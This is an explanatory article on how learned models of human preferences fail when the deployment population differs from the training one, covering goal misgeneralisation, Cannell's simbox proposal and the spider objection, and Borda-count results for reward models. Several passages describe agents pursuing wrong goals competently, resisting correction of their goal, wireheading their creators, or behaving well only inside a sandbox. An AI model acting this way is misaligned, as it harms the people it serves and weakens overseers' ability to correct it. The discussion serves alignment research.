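# Distributional Shift in Learned Models of Other Agents' Preferences

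## Learned utility functions and what changes with the population

An agent that acts for other people needs to estimate what they want, usually by watching or asking a limited number of them. The people it learns from are its training population, and those it later acts for, or among, are its deployment population. Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model learned and those in which someone uses it. Here the people themselves differ, so an estimate that fitted the training population well can be badly wrong about the deployment population.

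Language model developers routinely train a single model of human preferences on a limited pool of annotators and then use it to serve billions of people across cultures and languages. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) criticises this mismatch. A similar mismatch would arise under a proposal to raise altruistic agents in simulated societies and then have them act for humans.

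A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A preference model is an estimate of other agents' utility functions, learned from their choices, ratings or behaviour. In language-model training, it is called a reward model. In the usual method, described by Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a network trains on prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected response, and learns to give every response a single score, higher for the preferred one.

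Inverse reinforcement learning, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it, starts from recorded behaviour and searches for the reward that best explains it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace the inverse approach through machine learning and econometrics, where it is older. The largest application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

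Researchers infer a utility function instead of just copying what people did because it can also be applied to circumstances that nobody has recorded. In an example from Rawat and Rust, Denmark's tax on new cars had hardly varied, so past data could not show directly what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated what car owners wanted under the high tax and computed how they would behave under other rates. *What is ambitious value learning?* extends this idea to an AI that learns what humans care about and then pursues it more capably than humans can. The post lists distributional shift among the practical problems it sets aside by assuming unlimited data. This leaves out a major problem, because a learned utility function is most useful where data are lacking.

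### The choice formula

People do not choose the same way every time, so a preference model needs a rule that turns utilities into probabilities. The standard one is

P(x preferred to y) = σ(u(x) − u(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here u(x) and u(y) are the utilities of the two options, and σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal utilities give σ(0) = 0.5. The probability is 0.73 when u(x) is higher than u(y) by 1, 0.88 when it is higher by 2, and 0.12 when it is lower by 2. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and most reward models are based on it.

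The formula follows from a model of choice that Rawat and Rust work through. Each option has a utility that observers can hope to learn, plus a temporary shock that only the chooser observes. The chooser takes the option with the largest total. If the shocks come independently from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with spread τ, the chance of choosing x is e^(u(x)/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. With two options, this simplifies to σ((u(x) − u(y))/τ), and the standard formula uses units of utility in which τ equals 1. The chooser almost always takes the better option when τ is close to zero and chooses nearly at random when τ is very large.

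Only differences in utility affect choices, so adding ten to every outcome's utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Because τ divides the difference, an agent with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can produce the same choice data as an agent with mild preferences who chooses carefully.

A population is then a distribution over utility functions, which describes the possible functions and how common each one is. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the probability that a population prefers x to y as the average of its members' own probabilities. They argue that training on this average works well only if the raters represent the users the system will serve, and that it hides disagreement by treating the population as one person with the average view. Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026), in *Contextual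 Preference Distribution Learning*, propose learning the whole distribution, and letting it vary with context, rather than learning a single best estimate.

### Company or quiet

For example, a helper might be able to offer each person either company or quiet. In the training population, 80% want company and 20% want quiet, and for simplicity we assume everyone chooses what they want. A single utility function fitted to those choices assigns company a utility higher than quiet's by ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, since σ(1.39) = 0.8. The helper therefore always offers company and is right 80% of the time.

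In the deployment population, only 30% want company, so the best-fitting utility difference would be ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. The helper still uses the 1.39 it learned, so it keeps offering company and is right 30% of the time.

| What the helper does | Right in the training population | Right in the deployment population |
|---|---|---|
| Always offers company | 80% | 30% |
| Offers company to a random 80% of people | 68% | 38% |
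| Always offers quiet | 20% | 70% |
| Finds out what each person wants | 100% | 100% |

Always offering company was reasonable given the training data. Barreto and colleagues treat this kind of choice as a game in which the player must commit before learning which user will turn up, and the best strategy is to pick the majority's option every time. Spreading the offers in proportion to demand does worse in training and only a little better afterwards. If the helper learns what each person wants before it chooses, the drop from 80% to 30% does no harm. Performance therefore suffers only when the mix of people changes and the helper treats them all alike.

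### Situations, wants and choices

Populations can differ in the situations people face, as when a helper learns from people who have spent the day alone, then serves people home from a crowded office. They can also differ in what people want, as when one town likes visitors and another likes to be left in peace. Finally, they can differ in how wants turn into choices. People with the same wants may answer carefully in one place and in a hurry in another.

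A change of situation can by itself produce the entire fall from 80% to 30%. Suppose everyone in both populations has the same utility function, and wants company on 90% of evenings after a day alone but on only 10% of evenings after a day in a crowd. If seven evenings in eight follow a day alone, people want company on 80% of evenings. If only two in eight do, they want it on 30%. A helper that knew which kind of day each person had spent would be right 90% of the time in both populations.

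That knowledge doesn't help when the preferences differ. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri et al., 2025) gives region, demographic group, language and cultural change as reasons why a fixed set of recorded preferences can misrepresent the users a model meets.

When people change how they choose but not what they want, the harm comes from misreading their new choices. Suppose each person's utility for company exceeds that of the alternative by 1.39, and hurry doubles τ. The effective difference falls to 0.69, and the share of choices that go to company drops from 80% to 67%. Always offering company is as good a policy as before, because people's preferences haven't changed. But anyone who interpreted the new choices using the old τ would conclude that people wanted company less. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) models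 a similar problem among people who rate language-model responses, whose judgments may shift with their state at the time. States that vary independently around a stable preference only add noise, but if they lean persistently one way, the reward model can learn that bias as though it were part of what people want.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) makes a slightly different division for language models, separating the mix of groups, the prompts people send, and the preferences people express given a prompt and a pair of responses. The prompts correspond to situations. Expressed preferences, however, cover both noisy feedback and real differences in what people want, because a record of choices contains only which response somebody picked. Separating what people want from their habits of choice requires an assumption that the choice data doesn't provide.

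Situations are also easier to check in advance. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) makes this point about learned policies in general. One can often observe the circumstances in a new setting and correct for them directly, but one can't detect a change in how outcomes depend on circumstances until one observes outcomes. A helper can find out how many people in a new city work in crowded offices before it serves any of them, but it can learn only from them whether they want company after work.

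The distinction between a person's situation and their wants is clear enough for a helper choosing between company and quiet this evening, but it becomes less clear over a lifetime. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one commenter objects that different life experiences make someone a different person with different values, so even unlimited experiments on people in simulated lives would not reveal one complete utility function. The post's author suggests starting from the present person, memories included, but concedes that if experience changes people's values in this way, the search for a true human utility function is doomed.

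### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In the deployment population, the helper still finds visitors, agrees times and gets people through the door, but most of the people who receive these visits would rather not have had them. Researchers call this pattern goal misgeneralisation, and two groups defined it in 2022.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that goal misgeneralization occurs in reinforcement learning when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the intended one. Their main demonstration used CoinRun, a platform game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing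 the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

The cue and the goal do not have to coincide perfectly in training, though. In a maze game where the target was somewhere in a region around the top right corner, agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. This is closer to the helper's case, where "offer company" matched "offer what this person wants" only 80% of the time.

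Langosco and colleagues give a test for distinguishing an agent that has misgeneralised its goal from one that merely performs badly. They compare how well an agent's path is explained by an agent pursuing some reward and by a "device", a fixed policy that pursues nothing. If the goal-seeking explanation fits better and the true reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small gridworld, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading reliably for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and wandered once its starting point moved.

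*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning and requires that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, in the sense that a little tuning would get it there. In one example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, and the agent kept following, even though it could observe the negative reward it was accumulating. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Doing nothing in that environment usually scores 0 or 1, so the agent that could still follow a partner competently did much worse than one that did nothing.

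The same arithmetic applies to the helper if it scores +1 for each person who gets what they wanted, −1 for each who gets the opposite, and 0 when it fails to arrange anything. If it succeeds a fraction k of the time, its average score is k(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6k in the training population and k(0.3 − 0.7) = −0.4k in the deployment population. A more skilled helper therefore does more good in the training population but more harm, on average, in the deployment population. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes the general argument about agents that plan with one learned model to predict outcomes and another to score them. Better prediction makes such an agent more competent, but if the scoring is biased, it can also make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong outcomes.

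*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives decent evidence that a trained network's behaviour outside training can follow a coherent set of preferences that nobody intended. The study used 108 agents, each trained to reach one object in a maze, or one object and then another. Brown and Young put the agents in mazes with pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes that no agent had met, and fitted each agent's choices with the same formula, σ of a difference in scores. For 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Nothing in the training had required a consistent ranking. These are small networks in 8 × 8 mazes, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

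Whether the helper's failure is strictly goal misgeneralisation depends on how it learned. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people want, from goal misgeneralisation, which can occur even when the objective is right. If the helper was rewarded whenever someone in the training population got what they wanted, the feedback was correct and "always offer company" is a misgeneralised goal. If its designers instead froze the fitted utility function and set the helper to maximise it for the deployment population, the failure is misspecification, because the helper does exactly what they specified and the specification is wrong.

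The two helpers behave identically, but their failures are detected differently. Langosco and colleagues observe that an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on its own training reward, so anyone who keeps measuring that reward will see the fall from 80% to 30%. A helper with a frozen utility function still scores as well as before by that function, so nobody will see the fall until somebody asks the people it serves.

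## The proposal to raise altruistic agents in simulation, and the objection to it

Jacob Cannell's 2022 post "LOVE in a simbox is all you need" proposes raising artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) in simulated societies and keeping the designs that turn out altruistic. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a simbox is a simulation sandbox. Cannell wants agents to learn the values of whoever is around them and act on those values, rather than be given a list of human values. He thinks human altruism works in roughly this way.

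Cannell defines alignment as the degree to which one agent pushes the world in the direction other agents would push it if they could. He suggests expressing this mathematically as something like a weighted sum of dot products of utility functions. A dot product multiplies two agents' utilities for each outcome and adds up the results. If likes are scored above zero and dislikes below, it is positive for two agents who want the same things and negative for two who want opposite things. The helper that always offers company would therefore average above zero in its training population and below zero in its deployment population, without having changed. Alignment in this sense depends on both the agent and the population, so a high score in a simulation need not carry over to anyone outside it.

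### From a simulated childhood to the real world

The agents grow up in a simulated world where they learn, cooperate and compete to survive. In comments written before the post, Cannell names two drives behind the agents' early learning. Prediction trains an agent's model of the world, and empowerment, the pursuit of influence over its own future, trains its planning. Neither drive is altruistic, but an agent surrounded by others has to predict them to predict its world, which requires estimating what they want. *Blog post review* (McCluskey, 2022) describes key parts of human values as a by-product of this modelling.

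The altruism comes from connecting those estimates to the agent's own goal. In a passage that McCluskey quotes, Cannell would swap what the agent wants for itself for a weighted average of the utility functions it has estimated for everyone else. Written out, the new goal is

U(x) = w₁û₁(x) + w₂û₂(x) + … + wₙûₙ(x)

where ûᵢ(x) is the agent's estimate of how much agent i values outcome x, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. If uᵢ is what agent i really wants, the error in the new goal is the weighted average of the individual errors, ûᵢ(x) − uᵢ(x). Averaging helps with some errors and not others. With 100 equally weighted agents and independent errors of typical size 1, the error in the goal is about 0.1. If the agent makes the same error of size 1 about all 100, the error in the goal is still 1. Moving to an unfamiliar population tends to produce errors of the shared kind, because the agent is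 wrong about everyone there in the same way.

The "or empowerment" in the title refers to an alternative in which the agent tries to widen other agents' options without estimating how they would use those options. Cannell develops this idea in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022).

The simulators score a design by steering agents into situations where their actions affect others enough that those others would have strong opinions about the choice. Panels of human judges, who can inspect each agent's thoughts and history, rate what it does. Narrower AI systems learn to predict the ratings so that the scoring can scale up. The agents never see the ratings, so they can't learn to please the judges. Cannell expects an agent's scores to fluctuate as it grows up, since even very altruistic adults may once have been selfish children, and he wants to evaluate each design many times.

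The hardest test comes when one agent has won absolute power over its world. It can sacrifice its own life to resurrect and permanently empower everyone else, or sacrifice their lives to keep its power. Passing requires a great deal of altruism but very little knowledge of individual preferences, since nearly everyone would rather be alive and powerful. Another of Cannell's tests does require that knowledge. The simulators copy the other agents, living or dead, out of the simulation and let them choose which world to be resurrected into, so an agent that had misjudged its neighbours would do badly. Cannell compares this to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, an auction design that measures each participant's effect on everybody else. It's a good test of a preference model, but the agents choosing all come from the training population.

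The simulation would mainly produce a "seed", meaning the architecture and code without the numbers a network learns in training. In the discussion under *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* (2022), a post about a different plan for instilling values in AI, Cannell says the hard part is finding the right seed, which he guesses would run to about 100,000 lines. Finding it would take repeated experiments with populations of agents, preferably small ones. Once the designers are satisfied with their evaluations, they would deploy the result in the real world, where Cannell says it will learn and optimise for our values.

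Distributional shift arises if developers release an agent raised in the simulation, because it learned its preference model from simulated people. If they instead train the same seed again among humans, it learns a new preference model from them. This avoids the most obvious form of the problem, but the agent that passed the tests is then not the one people use. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this concern in the same discussion. He strongly favours sandbox tests, but worries that a seed could produce a well-behaved agent in the sandbox and a dangerous one when run with access to the real world. Cannell agreed that simboxes aren't sufficient for safety. Similarly, ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, didn't by itself produce human-level image recognition, because somebody still had to find a design that worked.

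### The spiders

A commenter under Cannell's post objected with a thought experiment. Suppose a simbox produces a superintelligent, maximally altruistic human, who then serves as the AI for a civilisation of spiders about as intelligent as people. The spiders are in our position.

1. The spiders' utility functions are very different from those of the simulated humans, especially if the others in the simulation were maximally altruistic too.
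2. Nothing makes the simulated human want to improve its model of the spiders. Replacing its utility function with its estimates of other agents' utility functions doesn't give it a reason to make those estimates better.
3. Selecting agents for altruistic behaviour probably makes their models of others less accurate.

The simulated human may therefore model the spiders wrongly, and leave out or underrate something they care about a great deal. The commenter's example is "the joy of consuming live prey". A kind person who had only known humans might well see that as a cruelty to abolish, and give the spiders painless prepared meals instead. The commenter suggests that an AI raised in simulation and serving humans could make the same mistake about romance, boredom, or having emotions that correspond to reality.

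The conclusion follows if the two populations want different things and the agent has no interest in correcting its model, even if selection for altruism has no effect on accuracy. Neither condition would do lasting harm without the other. The claim about selection concerns a separate source of error. If it's right, the agent would misjudge even the other simulated humans, before it met a spider.

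A simulation can model humans and still misrepresent the human population, as it would if everyone in it were altruistic. An agent raised only among altruistic people would have little experience of people who want things for themselves.

The same commenter saw no reason to expect the agent to avoid wireheading its creators (stimulating their feelings of reward directly instead of giving them what they want in the world). A simulated society might even conclude that its creators would want this on reflection. The commenter saw no obvious way to solve the problem without giving the agent access to physical reality. This looks like another case of the spider problem, because the estimate seems right from inside the simulation and nobody there can correct it.

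### Fixed and updating models

Whether the agent has a reason to improve its model depends on how the designers connect the model to the goal. They could use a fixed model, copying the agent's estimates at some point in its training and making the copy its goal. If the agent, a simulated human, then sees a spider choose live prey over a prepared meal, it can learn from this and may become very good at predicting what spiders eat. But its goal still ranks the prepared meal higher, so it treats the spiders' tastes as an obstacle to work around. Correcting the goal would look like a mistake to such an agent, because a later self that served live prey would score worse by its current goal.

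With an updating model, the agent's goal is whatever the spiders want, and its estimates are its current best guess at that. Every choice it sees is evidence about its own goal. Suppose the agent assigns a 90% probability to spiders preferring prepared meals by 2 units of utility and 10% to their preferring live prey by 2. By the choice formula, a spider picks live prey with probability 0.88 if it prefers live prey and 0.12 if it prefers prepared meals, so each such pick multiplies the odds that spiders prefer live prey by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4. The probability rises to 45% after one pick and 86% after two. If it had started at one in ten thousand, five picks would bring it to 69%.

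A model that updates on evidence can therefore recover quickly from a bad start, but only if the right answer is among the possibilities the agent considers, since no amount of evidence raises a probability of exactly zero. The agent also has to be right about how spiders' choices follow from their wants.

Cannell's wording also fits a design between these two, in which the goal refers to the agent's current estimates while training on prediction keeps revising them. Seeing the spiders eat would then change the goal whether or not the agent wanted it to change. This partly answers the commenter, because an agent can end up with a better model without wanting one. However, the agent chooses where to look, and if it judges every option by its current estimates, it gains nothing by looking for evidence against them. The commenter asked why the agent should improve its model instead of using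 the less accurate one it already has. That question has an easy answer for an updating model but no good answer for the other two designs.

McCluskey doubts that the connection would be simple to make. The idea seems to depend on developers being able to see into the agent well enough to find its estimates, and being able to replace its utility function. McCluskey thinks the utility function is unlikely to take a form that makes this easy, and at first expected agents to resist the change if developers waited too long. Cannell answered that agents in a simbox shouldn't know about utility functions or developers, and on reflection McCluskey couldn't see a likely way for them to resist. Timing still matters with a fixed model, because developers who replace the utility function early give the agent a child's understanding of other people as its permanent goal.

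### Cannell's replies

Cannell didn't think the difference between humans and spiders was a fundamental problem, because humans can extend empathy to any sentient agent. He said many people care about animals and would care about aliens and robots, and he mentioned a video he had recently seen of a child crying over dying leaves. Elsewhere he explains such empathy as a side effect of a very general mechanism for alignment, "arguably overly general". The child's reaction is good evidence that concern can extend to beings very unlike the ones it developed among, since children aren't taught to cry over leaves.

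But it isn't evidence that understanding extends as far as concern does. Leaves don't want anything, so the child cares a great deal but has a false model of them. Byrnes makes a similar point in the earlier exchange about simple animatronic robots, which viscerally seem to him to have agency even though he knows they don't. He says an AI that tried to empower every such robot would be doing the wrong thing. The simulated human could love the spiders and still take away their prey. So the reply removes a worry about whether the agent would care, but the objection never relied on that worry. The difference in wants is as large as before.

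Simulated agents might also fail to develop this breadth of concern. McCluskey accepts that people mostly learn their altruism but points out that nobody knows how much that learning depends on genetic nudges, which evolution may have had half a billion years to find. Developers might need to run a great many simulations to find substitutes for them.

Cannell also replied that an intelligent spider civilisation would simulate spiders anyway. This directly addresses the premise about different wants, and I think no defender of the thought experiment can dismiss it, because a sensible civilisation chooses a training population that resembles itself.

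That removes the most striking feature of the example, but the simulated spiders must match real ones in what they want as well as in their bodies. The spiders building the simulation would get this match automatically if they copied real spiders into it. If they designed the simulated spiders by hand, they would have to know what spiders value, and the agent could never learn about anything they forgot to include.

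The simulated agents would probably match humans only loosely. McCluskey presumes that most of them would be less capable than people, though more capable than characters in current video games. One reader of the review argued that a test is useful only if the agents are humanlike, and that this would require uploading, or copying human minds into computers. That seems too strong for a test of whether an agent is a ruthless conqueror, because the way it treats fairly crude simulated agents should reveal this. The argument is more persuasive for a test of whether the agent understands what humans want. Cannell says that real humans might take part in the early stages but wouldn't be necessary once the simulation was running.

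Cannell replied to the worry about accuracy that a wide circle of empathy doesn't preclude more detailed models of what other agents desire. This is true, since a vet can care about all animals and also know that a snake and a dog need different things. But the commenter claimed only that selecting for altruistic behaviour would probably reduce accuracy and that nothing in the design would make the agent restore it. An agent that could have a detailed model still needs something that leads it to build one, so Cannell's reply doesn't refute either claim.

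Cannell's best answer to the problem of motivation came in the exchange with Byrnes, who had asked whether an agent raised in a simulation without humans would be unprepared for them. Cannell said that agents should learn to optimise for others' values across a wide variety of agents, situations and value distributions, so that they generalise beyond any specific set of human values. An agent with a fixed model of what others want does poorly under this kind of training. For example, a helper that always offers company might be right 80% of the time in one society and 30% in the next, for an average of 55%. A helper that finds out what each person wants does well in both. Designers who keep the best performers across many societies will therefore tend to keep the agents that learn what others want, even if no agent started out with a reason to learn it.

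The CoinRun result gives this some support, since a little variation in the coin's position during training helped a lot. But the researchers varied the same feature that later changed, and simulators who don't know how the real world will differ have to vary everything that might matter. Cannell describes the task as covering "the near future multiverse" with simulated scenarios. He argues that this is in some ways easier than simulating nuclear weapons, where exact physics can matter a great deal, because intelligence and alignment work the same way under very different physics. Byrnes doubts that recognising agency and empowering others are such simple, universal principles. An agent raised in forty kinds of society might have learned how to learn what others want, or it might only have learned to tell which of the forty it was in. The two would look the same until the agent met others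 unlike any in its training.

Varied training also does not answer the claim that selection for altruism reduces accuracy. If agents with a distorted view of others score higher, they will do so whether they are trained in one society or forty.

### Villages and outgroups

Simulating a wide variety of agents takes a lot of computing power, and McCluskey's biggest concern about simboxes is that they won't get enough. Cannell would save some by simulating only the parts of the world that an agent interacts with. This reduces the computation spent on scenery, but the neighbours an agent deals with every day must still be simulated, because the agent needs to learn from them.

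McCluskey thinks a small village is probably enough to reveal many types of psychopathy, but that a larger population would be needed to see how an agent treats outgroups, the people it regards as outsiders. McCluskey asks what the AI equivalent would be of Dunbar's number, the rough limit, often put at 150, on how many people a human can maintain stable relationships with. A village below that limit may contain no outsiders, so an agent could pass every test there by being good to everyone it knows. Those tests would not show how the simulated human would treat an outgroup as extreme as the spiders.

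Small populations also miss rare preferences. If 1% of the deployment population has a preference, a random village of 150 has a 22% chance of containing nobody who shares it (0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). If one person in a thousand has it, the chance is 86%. McCluskey adds that an agent in a world with village-sized resources might be less ambitious than it would be in ours, so its behaviour could change with its circumstances even if its model of others were perfect.

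Cannell estimates that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at real-time speed or faster, but only if they share most of their skills, concepts and memories. Agents with so much in common will probably want similar things. If the correlation between any two agents' preferences is ρ, the average over n agents is as informative about a wider population as the average over n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. For 1,000 agents and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about 10 independent agents. Cannell warns that too much sharing produces a hivemind. McCluskey expects "mind-boggling practical difficulties" in trading off shared minds against a diverse set of instincts.

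In reply to the review, Cannell agreed that testing alignment requires enough other agents, of sufficient quality and perhaps diversity. He argued that large populations need little extra computation, since efficient training already runs many agents in parallel, and that simulators can add background characters almost without limit, as games do. McCluskey remained sceptical. Background characters take little computation because their minds are so simple, so they can make a population look larger without adding much to the range of wants that an agent learns about.

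## Preference models moved between human groups

Developers already fit preference models to some groups of people and use them for others, and economists have long done much the same with survey results. Human groups differ less from each other than humans do from the spiders in the thought experiment, so the errors should be smaller. They are also easier to measure, because researchers can ask people in the second group what they prefer.

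### One score for two groups

Suppose the helper's training population contains two groups. People in group 1 mildly prefer company, with u(company) − u(quiet) = 1. People in group 2 strongly prefer quiet, with a difference of −3. By the choice formula, a member of group 1 picks company with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.731, and a member of group 2 with probability σ(−3) ≈ 0.047. If 70% of people belong to group 1, the share of all choices that go to company is

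0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 ≈ 0.526

A single utility function has to reproduce that share, so the fitted difference is ln(0.526/0.474), or about +0.10. But people's actual utility differences average 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2. The helper learns to offer company, although quiet would give people more utility on average.

Now suppose the helper moves to a town where only 40% of people belong to group 1, and each group's preferences are the same as before. A fit to that town's choices would give about −0.75, and the average utility difference there is −1.4, but the helper still uses +0.10.

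| Share in group 1 | Choices that go to company | Fitted difference | Average utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | +1.00 | +1.0 |
| 80% | 59% | +0.38 | +0.2 |
| 70% | 53% | +0.10 | −0.2 |
| 40% | 32% | −0.75 | −1.4 |
| 0% | 5% | −3.00 | −3.0 |

The fitted difference favours company when group 1 is more than about 66% of the population, while the average favours it only above 75%. The thresholds differ because σ flattens out: a person with a difference of −3 already picks quiet 95% of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change their choices. If group 2 disliked company ten times as much, the fitted difference in a population that is 70% group 1 would fall only from +0.10 to +0.05, while the average would drop to −8.3.

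Nobody in this population is close to indifferent, although the fitted difference of +0.10 looks like near-indifference. The fitted value depends on both what each person wants and how many people of each kind there are, and the fit cannot separate the two. A population in which everyone had a difference of +0.10 would produce the same choices, and the helper's score would be right about everyone in it.

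### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the model's input, such as which person is choosing. They prove that with hidden context, even when there are more than two options, a single fitted utility function ranks options by their Borda count, which is the probability that a random person prefers the option to a random alternative. Designers don't usually have this rule in mind. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any score.

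Borda count is an old voting rule in which a ballot gives each candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. An agent trained to find the highest-scoring option is therefore looking for the Borda winner, and this approach shares the rule's known faults. For example, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, such as by ranking their favourite's main rival last, and so can the people who rate responses for a reward model.

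Siththaranjan and colleagues also write the Borda count as an average over people:

BC(a) = average of Fᵢ(uᵢ(a))

Here uᵢ(a) is person i's utility for option a, and Fᵢ converts it into the option's percentile in that person's ranking of all the options. Because the conversion comes before the averaging, the count keeps the order of each person's preferences but loses most of the information about their strength.

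In their example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information a low score. This spares most users a small annoyance but seriously harms the minority who need the grant to afford college. The low score is already a mistake in the training population, and it would affect most users if the same chatbot moved to a poorer district.

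Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fit ranks options by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for each option. Ordinary noise in people's judgements can meet this condition, but group differences usually won't, because groups tend to disagree a lot about some options and hardly at all about others.

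Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons without a reward model, has the same problem. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that DPO also follows Borda count. They point out that an option's Borda count depends on what people compared it with, so the ranking can change when the alternatives change, even if the people stay the same.

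In one of their examples, there are two equally common types of user. One type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value, at 5 against 4.5 for the first. DPO ranks the second response above the first if the third makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison and the other two split the rest evenly. At 4%, the order reverses. The first response beats the third in 57% of comparisons, while the second beats it in only 52%, so sampling the third response more often favors the first over the second. More data would not fix this, because the calculation already assumes infinite data.

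A change in how carefully people choose can have the same effect. If the three responses appear equally often, DPO ranks the first above the second when τ is 1 but reverses their order when τ is 2. Two populations with the same preferences could therefore produce opposite rankings because one answered more hastily.

Borda count can also favour compromises that few people strongly like. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium averages 1. But a medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so DPO ranks it first.

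They found a similar pattern in answers from 5,101 Americans to a Pew Research Center question about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Treating the four possible answers as options, they estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning valued each. Borda count ranked the third answer first, although each group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average value. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner. They chose this question as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are, but they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

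### What anonymous choices leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover average utility from anonymous comparisons, in a setting where people choose without noise. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous choice rule, including the standard formula. The two populations above show why. When 70% of people have a difference of +1 and 30% have −3, company gets 52.6% of choices and the average is −0.2. When everyone has +0.10, company gets the same share, but the average is positive. An algorithm given only the choices has to give the same answer for both populations.

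One of Shirali and colleagues' proofs takes this to an extreme by multiplying everyone's preferences by a large number, then adding indifferent people until the average returns to its original value. With a multiplier of 100 in the company example, 99% of the new population is indifferent and company gets 50.2% of choices, but the average is still −0.2. As the multiplier grows, the choices of any population treated this way approach those of an indifferent one.

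Shirali and colleagues argue for average utility as the target based on what choices can reveal. Adding a constant to one group's utilities doesn't change its choices, so they argue that it shouldn't change the combined ranking either. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum meets this requirement, and equal weight per person is the natural version. The requirement rules out, for example, maximising the utility of whichever group is worst off.

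The argument is sound, but it assumes that everyone's choices follow the formula with the same τ. If group 2 chooses more carefully than group 1, its preferences will look stronger than they are and will get extra weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues are more cautious about averages. They note that counting the strength of preferences would help the low-income students, but that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count at least limits how much any one person can change the result.

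Knowing a little about who made each choice helps. If the same person labels two comparisons, a developer can estimate how much people disagree, and Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. Their correction rests on the approximation

average of σ(d) ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V

where d is a person's utility difference, m is its average across people, V is its variance and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. They report that the correction helps in their experiments. It would not help with company and quiet, though. The variance in the 70% population is 3.36, and solving for the m that gives a share of 0.526 yields about +0.50, which is further from the true −0.2 than the uncorrected +0.10. The variance measures how much people disagree, but not which side holds the stronger views.

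If users of every type label every comparison, Shirali and colleagues can construct a training objective that converges on the right answer. But it learns only from comparisons on which all the types agree, and they prove that no direct objective of this kind can converge correctly if it also uses the rest. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more computation and storage. A helper that had learned +1 for group 1 and −3 for group 2 could then calculate the average for any new mix, such as −1.4 for the town where group 1 makes up 40%. It would still need to know the new mix, and each group would have to want the same things there as it did where the helper was trained.

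### Whose preferences reward models reproduce

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixing two rating criteria in a public data set of comparisons between chatbot responses. Raters picked the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness half agreed with raters on 72.6% of new helpfulness comparisons. On the same comparisons, a model trained only on the harmlessness half agreed with raters 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, and a model trained on both halves agreed 68.2% of the time.

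Another test used prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, and measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. The rates were 52.4% for the helpfulness model, 3.7% for the harmlessness model and 25.1% for the combined one. The helpfulness model's accuracy therefore fell to about chance on judgements unlike those it learned from. But the judgements differed because raters received different instructions, and instructions can set judgements further apart than culture or income would.

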